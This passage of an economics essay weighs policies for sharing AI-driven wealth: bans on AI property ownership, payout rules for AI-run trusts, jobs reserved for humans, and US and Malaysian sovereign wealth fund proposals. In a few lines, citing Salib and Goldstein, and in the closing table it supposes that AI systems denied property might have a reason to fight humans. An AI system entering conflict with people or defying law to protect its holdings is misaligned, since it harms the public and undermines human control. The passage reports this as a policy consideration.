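A government could also forbid AIs to own property, as several American states in effect do when they deny AIs legal personhood. All income from machines would then belong to humans, at least on paper, but an AI could still run a company or trust that benefits no human. Legislators could require AI-run trusts to pay out a share of their investments each year, as the United States requires most private foundations to do, at a rate of about 5 per cent. This would work much like the harvesting tax. They could also limit how many years a trust can tie up property, as English law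 long did, though some American states, including South Dakota, now allow trusts to last for ever.

Limits on what AIs can own don't help people without property if a few other humans own all the machines. Salib and Goldstein would also object to such limits, because they think AIs that can't own anything have less to lose from a conflict.

Reserving work for humans protects wages more directly. Korinek notes that the law already requires judges, legislators and company officers to be natural persons, and that many medical and legal services need a human professional. He expects some of these professionals to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice because their own judgement would often make it worse. He also expects pressure to relax the rules, for instance so that AI doctors can treat people who can't see a human doctor.

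Customers pay for this protection. If an AI could give a consultation for 5 and the law requires a human who charges 100, the patient in effect pays a tax of 95 to the doctor. A warehouse worker without a medical licence gains nothing from the rule and pays more for her own treatment. If the profession admits everyone who needs a job, its pay will fall. Some human work would survive without any law, because spectators want to watch human footballers and dancers, and many religions require human clergy.

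Governments could instead pay people only if they work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research in which Korinek and Megan Juelfs find that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when choosing whether to do it, such as a structured day or a more stable society. Otherwise people are better off getting the money either way and deciding for themselves whether to work.

### Plans in the United States

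The most ambitious American plan, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would transfer half the stock of each of the largest AI companies to the public. Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their stock. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate those businesses from their AI work.

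Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent dividend would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That is about 2 per cent of a $50,000 salary, so the fund would have to grow nearly fiftyfold before the dividend could replace that salary. AI companies still spending heavily to expand might not pay a 5 per cent dividend, in which case the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments.

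A tax on existing stock doesn't discourage investment if it comes as a surprise and investors believe it will never happen again. But this tax would also apply to each new company that reached the threshold. Suppose a start-up costs 60 to fund and has a one in ten chance of becoming worth 1,000. Its expected value is 100, so investors fund it. If they expect the tax to take half of the 1,000, the expected value falls to 50, which is less than the cost, so they don't fund it.

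Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a much smaller, voluntary contribution. Under his reported plan, each leading American developer would give 5 per cent of its shares to a national fund like Alaska's. The plan would probably need approval from Congress, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. The talks were very preliminary in early July 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026)), and Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part.

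Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value those stakes at about $800 billion and consider them far too small. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect $1.4 trillion over a decade and have no shares left. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion for a country with less than 2 per cent of America's population. But an $800 billion fund paying out 5 per cent a year would give each American only about $120 annually.

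President Trump has also discussed voluntary stakes, and his administration already owns 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. In February 2025 he signed an order calling for a national wealth fund. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an order can't create one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed public funds in principle, OpenAI in an April 2026 paper and Anthropic in a call for national sovereign wealth funds. OpenAI's paper also proposes taxes on robots, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), and higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder.

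#### A regulator that owns shares

DeHaven mainly objects that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help that company grow. Companies might welcome a government stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

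Sanders wants the government to use the fund's shares to influence the companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions that harm Americans. That might restrain companies when regulators fail to, but it would also give whoever controls the commission great power over the economy. Non-voting shares would avoid this, but the public would then receive income without having a say in the companies' decisions.

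DeHaven also distinguishes these plans from the Alaskan and Norwegian funds, whose money came from resources that the government already owned or controlled. Sanders argues that AI draws on a public resource too, because developers built it from humanity's collective knowledge. Neither Sanders's fund nor Altman's would hold land, so both would own the wrong assets if scarce land ended up earning nearly all income, as in the second land formula.

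### Countries without AI companies

An American fund that pays only Americans doesn't help someone in Kenya or Bolivia who loses her job to an American AI. Her government can tax the AI services its residents buy, wherever the seller is based, but much of the money may come from its own people. When sellers compete, a tax of 10 raises the price by 10, so buyers pay all of it. A monopolist bears part of the tax. In the earlier example of contract reviews, the firm without rivals charged 60, and a tax of 10 per review would raise its most profitable price only to 65. A poor country could collect about half of such a tax from the foreign company, if its residents could afford reviews.

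A government can also charge a foreign company for the land, water, minerals and electricity it uses in the country. The most it can charge depends on how much the company would lose by moving. If a site saves the company $50 million a year compared with the best site abroad, the company would stay if charged $40 million a year but leave if charged $60 million. A tax on land is safer than a tax on machines because land can't be moved abroad, but the land may rent for much less if the machines are moved.

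On 25 November 2026 Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he had asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund, with Sanders's plan as one of the models. Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026) reports that the country already sets conditions for foreign AI investors. Anwar's example was Google, which is investing $15 billion and is to train 1,000 young Malaysians and spend about $146 million on water infrastructure, equal to about 1 per cent of the investment. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that the government hadn't yet explained who would finance the fund or who would qualify for payments.

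A country could also insure itself by buying shares in foreign AI companies, because those shares rise most if AI transforms the economy. If a country with an average income of $2,000 invested 1 per cent of it, or $20 a person, every year for 20 years, each person's stake would grow to about $660 at a 5 per cent return, or about $3,700 at 20 per cent. If it waited until jobs had disappeared, it would have little income left to invest, and the shares might already cost far more.

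If a company moves, though, its foreign shareholders depend on the courts of its new country, which could favour local owners. Sanders's bill includes rules for companies that have shifted their legal headquarters abroad. Without agreement between countries, a heavy tax on AI capital in one country may mainly drive that capital to countries with lower taxes.

### Which rule blocks which route to poverty?

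Most of these rules can replace lost wages. Very few protect people from someone powerful enough to ignore the law.

| Rule | Falling wages | Dearer resources | Concentrated ownership | Insecure property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons charge or land value tax, shared equally | Replaces lost pay | Payments rise with rents | Shares income from resources, not machines | Needs a government that can collect |
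| Free housing and services | Covers basic needs | The government bears the cost | No effect | Lasts only while the government provides it |
| Public wealth fund | Pays dividends | Helps if it owns land or energy | Helps if it reinvests enough | Survives a company's move, not a hostile government |
| Shares for every person | Pays dividends | Helps if they include land or energy | Helps while people keep them | Gives people votes, but courts must enforce them |
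| Consumption tax, shared equally | Replaces lost pay | Payments may lag behind rents | Evens out spending more than wealth | Needs a government that can collect |
| Yearly tax on AI capital | Replaces lost pay | Payments may lag behind rents | Slows accumulation by AIs | Works only if AIs pay |
| Ban on AI ownership | No direct effect | Removes AIs as owners, not their demand | Keeps wealth human, perhaps in few hands | Might give AIs a reason to fight |
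| Jobs reserved for humans | Protects those jobs | No effect | No effect | Keeps some humans in courts and government |
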